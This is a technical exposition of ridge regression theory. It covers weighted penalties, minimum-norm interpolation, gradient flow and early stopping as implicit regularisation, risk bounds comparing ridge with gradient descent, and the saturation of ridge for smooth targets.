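A weighted penalty replaces λ‖b‖² with λbᵀWb, where W is a positive definite matrix. If W has the v_i as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues w_i, the shrinkage factor along v_i becomes s_i/(s_i + λw_i). Each direction then has its own penalty, λw_i, whose ideal value is σ²/(nθ_i²). In the thermometer example, a very large weight on v₂ reduces the error to 0.005.

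The Bayesian argument gives the same rule. If the prior covariance of β₀ is B, the matching penalty has λW = (σ²/n)B⁻¹, which is lighter where we expect a stronger signal. Setting c = W^(1/2) b turns ridge with any weighted penalty into ordinary ridge on the rescaled features XW^(−1/2), so changing the units of a temperature feature amounts to changing W.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derived the excess risk of weighted ridge for random inputs when n and p are both large and p > n. Among weightings that share their eigenvectors with the population covariance C, and with λ well tuned, the best weight in each eigenvector direction is the inverse of the expected squared signal in that direction. This weight doesn't depend on the variance of the inputs or on the noise level, which the tuning of λ accounts for.

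The expected signal in each direction is usually unknown and much harder to estimate than C, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone. Wu and Xu therefore also looked for the best weighting that depends only on C. This weighting gives each direction the inverse of the average squared signal among directions with the same population eigenvalue. If signal strength is unrelated to the eigenvalue, this is ordinary ridge. Otherwise, they suggest weighting by a power of C and choosing the exponent by cross-validation. In their numerical examples, some powers beat ordinary ridge. When the signal is concentrated in the high-variance directions and there is little noise, the best ordinary ridge penalty can be zero or negative.

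### Letting the penalty go to zero

For any direction with s_i > 0, the factor s_i/(s_i + λ) tends to 1 as λ → 0. For a direction with s_i = 0, it is 0 for every positive λ and stays there. The ridge solution therefore tends to

β̂ = ∑ (u_iᵀy / √(n s_i)) v_i, summed over the directions with s_i > 0.

As λ goes to zero, the ridge solution converges to X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which inverts each non-zero singular value and leaves the zeros as zeros. When p exceeds n, the objective with λ set to exactly zero has infinitely many minimizers, so the limit is needed to select X⁺y.

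Suppose p > n and no training input is a linear combination of the others, so that X has n non-zero singular values. Then X⁺y is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the training data exactly.

- **It fits exactly.** The predictions are Xβ̂ = ∑ u_i(u_iᵀy). The n vectors u_i are perpendicular unit vectors in an n-dimensional space, so this sum is y itself.
- **Every other exact fit is longer.** If b also fits exactly, then d = b − β̂ satisfies Xd = 0, which means that d is perpendicular to every training input. But β̂ is a combination of the training inputs, so d is perpendicular to β̂ too. By Pythagoras, ‖b‖² = ‖β̂‖² + ‖d‖², which exceeds ‖β̂‖² unless d = 0.

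If some training inputs are linear combinations of others, an exact fit may not exist, but the second step still shows that X⁺y is the shortest least-squares solution.

Suppose there is one training example, with features (1, 2) and label 1. The exact fits are the points on the line b₁ + 2b₂ = 1, including (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). The last is the shortest exact fit and the only one that is a multiple of (1, 2). Ridge gives (0.2, 0.4) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which approaches (0.2, 0.4) as λ → 0. Gradient descent started from zero also converges to this point, because its steps stay in the span of the training inputs.

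Quaini gives another characterisation of X⁺y, as a penalised fit whose penalty weight does not go to zero. Let Π be the projection onto the directions with s_i = 0. Minimising ‖y − Xb‖² + bᵀΠb gives X⁺y exactly. The penalty applies only to directions in which the training inputs do not vary, so it does not worsen the fit to the labels.

### Why an exact fit is still biased

The minimum-norm fit omits the part of β₀ in the zero-eigenvalue directions, so its bias is −Πβ₀. Its covariance is (σ²/n)Ĉ⁺, where Ĉ is the sample covariance. Weighting both by the population covariance gives the formula that Hastie and colleagues use for the minimum-norm fit:

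excess risk = β₀ᵀΠCΠβ₀ + (σ²/n) tr(Ĉ⁺C).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If p < n and the features are independent, Π is zero and the formula reduces to the variance of ordinary least squares.

A model can match every label, even noiseless ones, and still be biased. In the one-example case, suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0). The label 1 is then noiseless, and the fit (0.2, 0.4) reproduces it. But at a new input (1, 0), the fit predicts 0.2 when the correct value is 1. The training example determines the component of the true coefficients along (1, 2) but gives no information about the perpendicular component, which the minimum-norm rule sets to zero. If the true coefficients were (0.2, 0.4), the label would be the same and the zero would be correct.

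The amount of signal lost depends on where the signal lies relative to the span of the training inputs. For independent Gaussian features with unit variance, this span is a random n-dimensional subspace. Hastie and colleagues use a symmetry argument to show that it contains, on average, a fraction n/p of the squared length of any fixed target. The expected squared bias is therefore r²(1 − n/p), where r² = ‖β₀‖². With 100 examples and 1,000 such features, the fit misses on average 90% of the squared signal, even if the labels have no noise.

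Choosing the exact fit with the smallest bᵀWb instead of the smallest ‖b‖² would fill in the missing directions differently. Wu and Xu found that the weighting that minimises bias then differs from the one that minimises variance. When W and C share their eigenvectors, W = C minimises the variance. The noise contributes to the fit a vector b that interpolates ε, and this vector's contribution to the error on new inputs is bᵀCb, which W = C makes as small as an exact fit allows. The bias is smallest when W is the inverse of the expected squared signal in each direction, as in tuned weighted ridge. With λ fixed at zero, no penalty controls the noise, so the choice of W has to balance bias and variance.

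### Why more features can mean a shorter solution

Adding a feature to an interpolating model cannot lengthen its minimum-norm solution. The old solution, with a zero for the new coefficient, still fits every label, so the new minimum is at most as long. It is usually shorter, because the model can spread the fit over more coefficients. In the one-example case, the first feature alone requires a coefficient of 1. Adding the second feature, with value 2, reduces the squared length to 1/5. With a third feature, also of value 2, the solution is (1/9, 2/9, 2/9), and its squared length is 1/9.

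The noise part of the fit, X⁺ε, is the shortest vector that interpolates ε, so it also shrinks as features are added. In this sense, a larger model can be less sensitive to label noise even without an explicit penalty.

For independent unit-variance features, with n and p both large and p > n, Hastie and colleagues find that the expected squared length approaches

r² n/p + σ² n/(p − n).

With n = 100 and r² = σ² = 1, this is about 10.9 at p = 110, 1.5 at p = 200 and 0.21 at p = 1,000. Both terms fall as p grows, but only the fall in the second is an improvement. The first falls because the training inputs span a smaller share of the feature space, so the fit recovers less of the target. The second grows without limit as p approaches n from above, which causes the peak in double descent.

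### Ridge as gradient flow with random restarts

Ridge regression can also arise from a process that contains no penalty at all. Gradient flow, started from zero and stopped at time t, has the shrinkage factor 1 − e^(−ts). Suppose the stopping time is random, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. The average factor is then

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) (1 − e^(−ts)) dt = 1 − λ/(s + λ) = s/(s + λ),

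which is the ridge factor for every s. Tibshirani (2022), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Generalizable Learning*, stated this identity and noted that it explains the usual matching of λ with 1/t. If a single stopping time has to stand in for the whole distribution, its mean is a natural choice.

Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, gave the random time a physical interpretation. Let gradient flow run indefinitely, but send the coefficients back to zero at random moments, which occur at a constant rate λ regardless of what has happened before. After a long while, the time since the last restart has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, so the average position is the ridge solution. The average m along v_i also follows directly from a balance of two forces. Flow pulls m towards the least-squares estimate a at rate s_i, and restarts pull it back to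 zero at rate λ:

dm/dt = s_i(a − m) − λm.

The two pulls cancel at m = a s_i/(s_i + λ). By the time of a typical restart, the flow has nearly converged in directions where s_i is much larger than λ and has barely moved in directions where s_i is much smaller.

The runs match ridge only on average. In a direction with s = λ, ridge always fits half of the least-squares estimate, whereas a single run observed at a random moment is equally likely to have fitted any fraction of it between 0 and 1. Jolakoski shows that this extra variation can only increase the expected parameter error, so the restarts help explain ridge but are not a better way to compute it.

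Other restart schedules produce different filters. Restarting at regular intervals of length T and averaging over the cycle gives the factor 1 − (1 − e^(−sT))/(sT) at eigenvalue s, which no single ridge penalty matches for every s. Jolakoski proves that, among schedules with independent and identically distributed intervals, only those with exponentially distributed intervals reproduce the ridge filter at every s. In a simulation with 80 examples, 120 features and all the signal in two high-variance directions, the regular-interval filter had about 3% lower test error than ridge when both were tuned on validation data. A hard cutoff had about 8% lower test error than ridge.

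## Gradient flow and early stopping

Gradient descent on the training error uses no penalty, but stopping it early shrinks the least-squares estimate much as ridge regression does. The exact solution of gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, shows how this shrinkage arises.

### Solving the flow

Gradient flow on (1/2n)‖y − Xb‖² from a zero start follows the equation

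db/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xb)/n, with b(0) = 0.

Write m_i = v_iᵀb for the coefficient along v_i, and a_i = u_iᵀy/√(n s_i) for the least-squares estimate there. Taking the component of both sides along v_i gives a separate equation for each direction:

dm_i/dt = s_i(a_i − m_i).

The gap a_i − m_i shrinks at rate s_i. It starts at a_i, so at time t it is a_i e^(−ts_i), and therefore

m_i(t) = (1 − e^(−ts_i)) a_i.

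The gradient has no component in a direction with s_i = 0, so the coefficient there stays at zero. Ali and colleagues write the solution in matrix form as (XᵀX)⁺(I − exp(−tXᵀX/n))Xᵀy.

The shrinkage factor 1 − e^(−ts) depends only on the product ts. Along a given direction, gradient flow has fitted 10% of the least-squares estimate by time 0.1/s, 63% by time 1/s and 95% by time 3/s, so 1/s is the time scale for fitting that direction.

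For the two thermometers, the time scales are about 0.5 for the sum of the coefficients and 50 for their difference. If the least-squares fit is (1, 0), gradient flow passes through (0.32, 0.31) at t = 0.5, (0.55, 0.45) at t = 5 and (0.82, 0.18) at t = 50. The flow first raises both coefficients together, then slowly separates them. Stopping at t = 5 keeps nearly all of the well-determined sum but only about a tenth of the badly determined difference.

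### Signal in strong directions comes before noise in weak ones

The table follows the three-direction example through training, with squared bias plus variance in each cell.

| t | s = 1 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | Parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 + 0.004 | 0.819 + 0.001 | 0.980 + 0.000 | 1.939 |
| 10 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.135 + 0.040 | 0.819 + 0.009 | 1.013 |
| 70 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.000 + 0.100 | 0.247 + 0.253 | 0.610 |
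| 1,000 | 0.000 + 0.010 | 0.000 + 0.100 | 0.000 + 1.000 | 1.110 |

By t = 10, gradient flow has fitted essentially all the signal in the strongest direction, while the variance in the weakest is still below 1% of its final value. But flow filters signal and noise in the same way, so it has also missed 90% of the signal in the weakest direction. Stopping at t = 10 would be a mistake for a target whose signal lies mostly in that direction.

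The best factor for a single direction is R_i/(1 + R_i), where R_i is its signal-to-noise ratio. Flow reaches that factor at time

t_i = log(1 + R_i)/s_i.

In the example, this gives stopping times of 4.6, 24 and 69 for the three directions. The best single stopping time is about 70, close to the last, because training longer than necessary adds very little variance in the two stronger directions. For random inputs, Cheng characterises the best time as one at which the variance rises as fast as the squared bias falls, but leaves deriving stopping rules to future work.

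### The penalty that flow minimises

Flow stopped at time t is also exactly a ridge fit with a weighted penalty. It minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + bᵀQb,

where Q has the v_i as eigenvectors, with eigenvalues q_i. Setting the weighted-ridge factor s_i/(s_i + q_i) equal to 1 − e^(−ts_i) and solving for q_i gives

q_i = s_i/(e^(ts_i) − 1).

If V has the v_i as columns and S is the diagonal matrix of the s_i, the penalty matrix is

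Q_t = VS(e^(tS) − I)⁻¹Vᵀ.

When s_i = 0, the formula for q_i gives 0/0, so we use its limit, 1/t. Every q_i is then positive, so the penalised problem has exactly one solution.

Since q_i falls as s_i grows, no single ridge penalty reproduces gradient flow when the data have at least two different non-zero eigenvalues. At t = 100, the penalties in the example are about 0.0058 in the weakest direction, 0.0000045 in the middle one and less than 10⁻⁴³ in the strongest. Ridge with λ = 1/t applies a penalty of 0.01 in all three directions.

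Setting λ = 1/t matches ridge to gradient flow in the weak directions, where ts is small and both shrinkage factors are close to ts. In other directions, flow keeps more of the least-squares estimate than ridge does. The gap is widest near s = 2.5/t, where flow keeps 92% and ridge keeps 71%. Even so, Ali and colleagues prove that flow's parameter error is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t.

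The penalty also corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the target. With Gaussian noise, flow at time t is the posterior mean under a prior with variance σ²/(nq_i) along v_i. At t = 100 in the example, that variance is 1.7 in the weakest direction and about 2,200 in the middle one. Early stopping therefore suits targets with far more signal in the strong directions than in the weak ones. Ali and colleagues use this correspondence to show that flow is admissible, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well for every target and better for some.

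A looser version of the link holds for other losses. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, consider gradient descent from zero on any smooth convex loss f, such as the logistic loss. After k steps of size η, with λ = 1/(ηk), the value of f(b) + (λ/4)‖b‖² at the current coefficients is at most the minimum of f(b) + λ‖b‖². This bounds a penalised objective but does not imply that the coefficients are close to the ridge solution.

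### Finite steps

Gradient descent with step size η updates the coefficients by

b_k = b_(k−1) + (η/n)Xᵀ(y − Xb_(k−1)).

Each step multiplies the gap along v_i by 1 − ηs_i, so after k steps the residual filter is (1 − ηs)^k. Training converges if |1 − ηs_i| < 1 in every direction with s_i > 0, which means η < 2/s₁, where s₁ is the largest eigenvalue.

For the thermometers, this limit is about 1.01. With η = 1.1, each step multiplies the gap in the sum by −1.18, so training diverges. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) shows that gradient descent converges fastest at η = 2/(s₁ + s_p), where s_p is the smallest eigenvalue. Here that is η = 1, which multiplies the two gaps by −0.98 and 0.98. Both directions then converge equally fast, so stopping early no longer favours the strong one. Keeping η at or below 1/s₁ prevents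 overshooting and ensures that stronger directions converge first. At η = 1/s₁, a direction with eigenvalue s takes about s₁/s steps to learn, or 99 steps for the difference between the thermometers' coefficients.

Gradient descent approximates flow at time t = ηk. For η < 1/s₁, Ali and colleagues bound the distance between the two, at every step up to time t, by

(η‖Xᵀy‖/2n)(e^(ts₁) − 1).

This bound vanishes as η shrinks with t fixed, but it can be far too large at ordinary step sizes. With s₁ = 1 and t = 100, the exponential in it is about 10⁴³. Comparing the filters directly gives a much smaller bound. When ηs is small, (1 − ηs)^k and e^(−ηks) differ by at most about 0.18ηs for any number of steps k. In the weakest direction of the example, 200 steps of size 0.5 leave 36.7% of the signal unfitted, and gradient flow leaves 36.8%.

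In practice the step size often changes during training. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, derive the exact path for any schedule η₁, η₂, and so on. From a zero start, the residual filter after k steps is

ψ(s) = (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)…(1 − η_k s).

For small steps, this is close to e^(−ts), where t is the sum of the step sizes. If the jth step has size η/j, the sum after k steps grows only like η log k, so reaching time t takes roughly e^(t/η) steps.

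Almost any schedule also has an equivalent penalty, q = sψ/(1 − ψ) in a direction with eigenvalue s. This penalty can be negative if large steps make ψ negative. Conversely, Sonthalia and colleagues show that one step from zero reproduces ridge exactly if the step size along v_i is 1/(s_i + λ). This requires a separate step size for every singular direction, which ordinary gradient descent does not have.

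### Why training ends at the minimum-norm fit

If p > n and the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the labels exactly. They all have the same training error, but gradient descent started from zero always reaches the shortest.

Every update is Xᵀ times a vector, so it is a linear combination of the training inputs. Coefficients that start at zero therefore stay in the row space of X, the set of all such combinations. With a small enough constant step, the gap closes in every direction with s_i > 0, so the limit fits every label exactly. By the earlier proof for X⁺y, every other exact fit differs from X⁺y by a vector perpendicular to all the training inputs, so it lies outside the row space. The limit is therefore X⁺y, the minimum-norm interpolator.

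The same argument applies to stochastic gradient descent and momentum. Their updates are also combinations of training inputs, so if they start from zero and converge to an exact fit, they reach the same minimum-norm solution. Adam scales the step separately for each parameter, which can move the coefficients out of the row space.

### Starting from other coefficients

From a general start b(0), the flow solution along v_i is a weighted average of the start and the least-squares estimate:

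m_i(t) = e^(−ts_i) m_i(0) + (1 − e^(−ts_i)) a_i.

Where s_i > 0, the influence of the start fades. Where s_i = 0, it never does. If Π is the projection onto the zero-eigenvalue directions, training converges to

X⁺y + Πb(0).

Paik and colleagues describe this limit as the projection of the starting point b(0) onto the set of solutions, which is the exact fit nearest to b(0). When b(0) = 0, this is the minimum-norm solution.

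In the earlier case of one training example, with features (1, 2) and label 1, training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4). If it starts at (1, 1), the initial prediction is 3, and training moves the coefficients along (1, 2) until they reach (0.6, 0.2). If it starts at (1, 0), the prediction is already correct, so the coefficients never move.

These fits agree on the training example but not on new inputs. Averaged over the label noise, the limit has squared bias

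(b(0) − β₀)ᵀΠCΠ(b(0) − β₀).

The starting coefficients act as a guess at the part of the target that the data do not determine. If the true coefficients are (1, 0), starting from (1, 1) instead of zero raises the prediction at a new input (1, 0) from 0.2 to 0.6, closer to the correct value of 1. A random start unrelated to the target would, on average, increase the error.

Adding a ridge penalty to the training objective removes the dependence on initialization. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero in every direction, including those with s_i = 0, so gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to the ridge solution from any starting point.

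### Other geometries select other fits

Gradient descent prefers short vectors because it measures distance in the ordinary Euclidean way. Its next position minimises η∇f(b_k)ᵀb + ½‖b − b_k‖², where f is the training loss. Mirror descent replaces the second term with a Bregman divergence,

D(b, b′) = φ(b) − φ(b′) − ∇φ(b′)ᵀ(b − b′),

for some convex function φ. Choosing φ(b) = ½‖b‖² gives back gradient descent. Under conditions on φ, the step sizes and the solution set, Paik and colleagues prove that mirror descent converges to the solution with the smallest divergence from the start.

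For positive coefficients, one choice is φ(b) = ∑(b_j log b_j − b_j). Each update then multiplies each coefficient by e raised to −η times its gradient. In the one-example case, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so from a start of (c, c) the coefficients keep the form (cz, cz²) for some positive z. With c = 0.001, the only exact fit of this form is about (0.02, 0.49). Gradient descent from the same start ends at about (0.2, 0.4). As c shrinks to zero, the multiplicative method approaches (0, 0.5), which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.

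### When stopping early helps

Sonthalia and colleagues ask when some finite stopping time beats training to convergence. Their answer holds for any feature matrix, any covariance C of new inputs and a wide range of schedules with steps no larger than 1/s₁. It concerns the average over random targets: the entries of β₀ − b(0) are independent, with mean zero and variance τ². The cross terms in the excess risk then average to zero, and each direction with s_i > 0 contributes

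(v_iᵀCv_i) × [τ²ψ_i² + (σ²/n)(1 − ψ_i)²/s_i].

The bracket is smallest at ψ_i = λ*/(s_i + λ*), where λ* = σ²/(nτ²) is the best ridge penalty. As training proceeds, ψ_i falls from 1, and the direction's contribution falls until ψ_i reaches λ*/(s_i + λ*), then rises as training fits more noise.

If the step sizes sum to infinity, ψ_i tends to zero in every direction the data cover, so each direction eventually passes its best point. The average risk must then rise late in training, so some finite stopping time is better than convergence. This holds for constant steps and for steps of η/j, whatever the spectrum, as long as the labels contain noise. The theorem does not guarantee that the risk has only one minimum. Different directions pass their best points at different times, so test error can fall twice.

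Stopping early cannot help if the step-size schedule never fits any direction past its best point. In the three-direction example, steps of 0.5/j² leave 36%, 92% and 99% of the signal unfitted even after infinitely many steps. For a target with equal signal in each direction, the best amounts to leave unfitted are 1%, 9% and 50%. The risk therefore falls at every step, but only because the steps shrink so fast that learning ends much too soon.

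For a fixed target, the same argument works with θ_i² in place of τ² if C and the sample covariance have the same eigenvectors. If they do not, the cross terms remain and the theorem does not apply.

### Combining early stopping with a ridge penalty

When gradient descent minimises the ridge objective instead of the plain training error, its shrinkage factor rises from 0 towards s/(s + λ). For a random target with equal average signal in every direction, the best factor is s/(s + λ*). If λ < λ* and the step sizes sum to infinity, the shrinkage factor eventually exceeds the best one in every direction, so stopping early still helps. If λ ≥ λ*, it never exceeds the best one, and every step reduces the average risk. Sonthalia and colleagues proved both results for general step-size schedules. Stark and Steinberger independently proved the second for constant step sizes.

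Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a smaller penalty with early stopping "may outperform" full training with λ*. However, Stark and Steinberger prove that no combination of penalty, step size and stopping time gives a lower excess risk than ridge with λ* on average over such targets, because ridge with λ* already has the best factor in every direction. A smaller penalty with early stopping could still do better for particular targets, such as those with their signal concentrated in a few strong directions.

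Sonthalia and colleagues illustrate the theorem with n = 40 and p = 100. The inputs are Gaussian, and the variance of the j-th feature is proportional to 1/j². They average over 800 random targets with variance 0.01 per coefficient and use noise of variance 0.35², which makes λ* about 0.306. Gradient descent takes constant steps of 0.01/s₁.

| Penalty λ | λ/λ* | Does stopping early help? |
|---|---|---|
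| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.06125 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 0.30625 | 1 | No |
| 0.49 | 1.6 | No |

With the two smaller penalties, the lowest risk during training was close to the risk of fully trained ridge with λ*. These settings make such agreement likely because the best shrinkage factors are small. The largest feature variance is only 0.01, about a thirtieth of λ*, so the best factor is roughly 0.03 even in the strongest direction. At such small values, the factors for ridge and early stopping are both nearly proportional to s, so one method can closely match the other.

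A second set of experiments used 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated targets and noise. On MNIST without a penalty, early stopping helped under all but one of six step-size schedules. The exception cut the step size by 1.75% at every iteration, which shrank the steps too quickly for overfitting to set in. A penalty of λ*/2 reduced the benefit of stopping early, and with a penalty of 1.5λ* the risk fell throughout training. The CIFAR-10 results followed the same pattern.

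## How ridge regression, early stopping and other filters compare in risk

The risk of gradient flow stopped at time t = 1/λ is never much higher than that of ridge regression with penalty λ. But for some targets, ridge regression has a higher risk than gradient flow by a factor that grows with the sample size, even with the best possible penalty.

### The 1.69 bound

Write x = ts for a direction with eigenvalue s. With λ = 1/t, ridge leaves a fraction 1/(1 + x) of the signal unfitted and flow leaves e^(−x). Ali and colleagues compare the two methods through a pair of inequalities that hold for every x ≥ 0:

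e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x),

1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 x/(1 + x).

The first inequality follows from e^x ≥ 1 + x and means that flow never has more bias than ridge. The second inequality limits how much more flow can keep of the least-squares estimate than ridge does. The ratio of flow's shrinkage factor to ridge's peaks near x = 1.79, where flow keeps 83% of the estimate and ridge keeps 64%.

Variance is proportional to the square of the shrinkage factor, so gradient flow's variance in any direction is at most 1.2985² (just under 1.6862) times ridge's. Its squared bias is no larger than ridge's. The total error in each direction is therefore at most 1.6862 times ridge's, and so is the sum over directions. This holds for every feature matrix, target, noise level and stopping time. The same bound holds for the in-sample prediction error, because it only weights each direction's error by s_i.

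The ratio gets close to 1.69 only if almost all the error is variance in directions with s near 1.79/t. In the three-direction example with equal signals, ridge has error 0.601 at λ = 0.01 and gradient flow has error 0.645 at t = 100, a ratio of 1.07. If the weakest direction has no signal, the errors are 0.351 and 0.510, a ratio of 1.45. But for that target, flow has error 0.134 at its best stopping time, lower than ridge's 0.182 at its best penalty. Comparing the methods at λ = 1/t therefore doesn't reliably show which is better when each is tuned.

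### When both methods are tuned

Suppose the signal has the same average size in every direction. Ridge with the best penalty λ* then has the ideal shrinkage factor everywhere, so flow cannot beat it. To see how far behind flow can be, Ali and colleagues stop it at t = 1/λ*. With x = s/λ*, flow's average error in a direction, divided by ridge's, is

(1 + x) [e^(−2x) + (1 − e^(−x))²/x].

This equals 1 at x = 0, rises to 1.2147 near x = 3.2, and falls back towards 1 as x grows. A better stopping time can only lower flow's error, so the ratio of the two tuned errors lies between 1 and 1.2147. The result holds for parameter error, in-sample error and excess risk.

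The two methods were closer still in simulations. Ali and colleagues used 500 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, with r² = σ² = 1, and compared 200 settings of each method. With λ = 1/t, flow's average parameter error was at most 1.2164 times ridge's, and its minimum error was 1.0036 times ridge's minimum. When they instead paired each flow solution with the ridge solution of the same length, flow's error was at most 1.0050 times ridge's. They had no explanation for this agreement. Results were similar for heavy-tailed, binary and correlated features.

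### New inputs and a fixed target

Ali and colleagues proved the 1.6862 bound for excess risk only on average over targets with equal signal in every direction, and left open whether it holds for a fixed target. Averaging removes the cross terms between directions, which leaves a weighted sum to which the two inequalities apply.

At matched settings, t = 1/λ, no constant multiple of ridge's risk bounds the risk of gradient flow for every X and every covariance C of new inputs. Suppose the sample eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1, the true coefficients along v₁ and v₂ are 1 and −1, and the labels contain no noise. Ridge with λ = 0.1 leaves 1/11 unfitted along v₁ and −1/2 along v₂. Flow at t = 10 leaves almost nothing along v₁ and −0.37 along v₂. If every new input is a multiple of 5.5v₁ + v₂, ridge's two errors cancel and its risk is zero, while flow's risk is positive. The new inputs in this example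 are perfectly correlated along two directions that are uncorrelated in the training data, so a general bound needs an assumption that links C to the sample covariance.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, supply such assumptions and prove the comparison up to a constant:

- The training and new inputs are independent draws from one distribution. After rescaling to unit variance, their components along the population eigenvectors are independent, with tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian of some fixed scale.
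- The linear model is correct, and the label noise has mean zero and variance σ² at every input.
- The variance of the true signal is at most a fixed multiple b of σ².

The comparison also needs a symmetry condition to remove the cross terms. In the main theorem, the target's components along different population eigenvectors are uncorrelated, as they would be after flipping the sign of each component of any fixed target at random. If the target is fixed, the rescaled inputs must instead have symmetric distributions. The comparison is then slightly looser, because it is between a high-probability bound for gradient descent and the expected error of ridge.

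Under these conditions, for every penalty λ ≥ 0 there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent is at most c times that of ridge regression, except with probability exponentially small in n. The constant c depends only on b and the tails of the inputs, and can exceed 1.69. This bound covers targets with most of their signal in a few directions, which the earlier average-case result does not.

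The proof starts from known upper and lower bounds on ridge's excess risk that agree up to a constant. Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent satisfies the same upper bound, with 1/(ηk) in place of λ after k steps of size η. This proves the comparison except when there is so much noise that ridge's excess risk is at least some constant times σ². In that case gradient descent can stop before its first step, so that it predicts zero everywhere and has an excess risk of at most bσ². The proof needs a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio to get this last bound.

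The theorem excludes negative penalties, which are sometimes the best choice for ridge when there is little noise. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would also match ridge with a negative penalty if it used step sizes between 1/s₁ and 2/s₁, which are large enough to overshoot.

Much less is known about other losses. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any smooth convex loss, matched gradient-descent and ridge solutions differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees. Paik and colleagues prove that early stopping has an excess risk of at most order √(p/n), up to logarithmic factors, for a family of losses that includes logistic loss. Ridge has an upper bound of the same order, but this does not show that the actual errors are close.

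### Why ridge cannot exploit very smooth targets

Ridge can also have higher risk than gradient flow, because its squared bias in the strong directions falls only as λ², while flow's falls faster than any power of λ. The standard way to measure the effect on risk uses two conditions. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of the population covariance, in decreasing order, and θ_i the target's coefficient along the i-th eigenvector.

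The capacity condition requires the eigenvalues to fall at least as fast as i^(−a), for some a > 1. The source condition requires

∑ λ_i^(1−2r) θ_i²

to stay below a fixed constant. At r = 0, this only limits the variance of the signal, and at r = 1/2 it limits the squared length of the coefficient vector. A larger r forces the signal into the strong directions. For kernels these are typically the smooth components of a function, so r measures the smoothness of the target.

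To derive the rates, we balance bias against variance and treat the sample eigenvalues as if they were the population ones. With penalty λ, about λ^(−1/a) eigenvalues exceed λ, so the variance is of order λ^(−1/a)/n. The i-th direction contributes λ_iθ_i²ψ(λ_i)² to the squared bias. This contribution equals the direction's term in the source condition times λ_i^(2r)ψ(λ_i)², so the squared bias is at most a constant times the largest value of s^(2r)ψ(s)².

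For flow at t = 1/λ, that quantity is s^(2r)e^(−2s/λ). It peaks at s = rλ, where it is proportional to λ^(2r), for every r. Setting λ^(2r) equal to λ^(−1/a)/n gives λ = n^(−a/(1+2ar)) and an excess risk of order

n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)).

No method has a better worst-case rate over all problems that satisfy the two conditions.

For ridge, the quantity is s^(2r)λ²/(s + λ)². If r ≤ 1, it is again of order λ^(2r), and ridge attains the same rate. If r > 1, it keeps growing with s, so the strongest direction determines the bias, which is of order λ² however large r is. The balance then gives the rate for r = 1,

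n^(−2a/(1+2a)).

Ridge regression saturates at r = 1, meaning that extra smoothness beyond this point no longer improves its worst-case rate. Tuning the penalty λ cannot help, because even a target that lies entirely along the first eigenvector, which satisfies the source condition for every r, leaves a squared bias of order λ² and a variance of order λ^(−1/a)/n.

When a = 2 and r = 2, the error falls as n^(−8/9) for gradient flow and as n^(−4/5) for ridge. To remove the bias in the strong directions, ridge needs a penalty of about n^(−2/5), whereas flow can stop at t = n^(2/9). With a million examples, ridge then fits about 16 directions and flow about 5, so ridge fits more noise. Ignoring constants, ridge's error is larger by a factor of n^(4/45), which is 3.4 at a million examples and reaches ten only at about 10¹¹ examples.

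In 2007, Yao and colleagues noticed that gradient descent seemed to avoid saturation, but they were comparing the best upper bounds then available. Wu and colleagues compare the actual risks. Together, their results show that gradient descent dominates ridge, meaning that its risk is never worse by more than a constant factor and is sometimes better by a power of n.

### Iterated ridge

Iterated ridge saturates later than ordinary ridge. After q passes, it leaves about (λ/s)^q of the signal in a strong direction, so the squared bias there falls as λ^(2q). The balance above then gives the best rate for every r up to q. In the theory of spectral methods, q is called the filter's qualification. Lu and colleagues list it as 1 for ridge, q for q-pass iterated ridge and infinity for gradient flow.

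The table gives the power of 1/n in the excess risk for a = 2.

| Smoothness r | Ridge | Two passes | Three passes | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.923 | 0.941 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second pass. The extra passes add little computation because each one solves a linear system with the same matrix, XᵀX + nλI, which only has to be factorised once.

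### Saturation in high dimension

The rates above are for a fixed spectrum as n grows. Lu and colleagues let the input dimension d grow too, with n proportional to d^γ and inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. For smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, the eigenvalues fall into groups of similar magnitude. One constant function has an eigenvalue of order 1, d linear functions have eigenvalues of order 1/d, and about d²/2 quadratic functions have eigenvalues of order 1/d². Lu and colleagues derive the order of the excess risk for each power-law scaling of the penalty or stopping time, including an exact fit.

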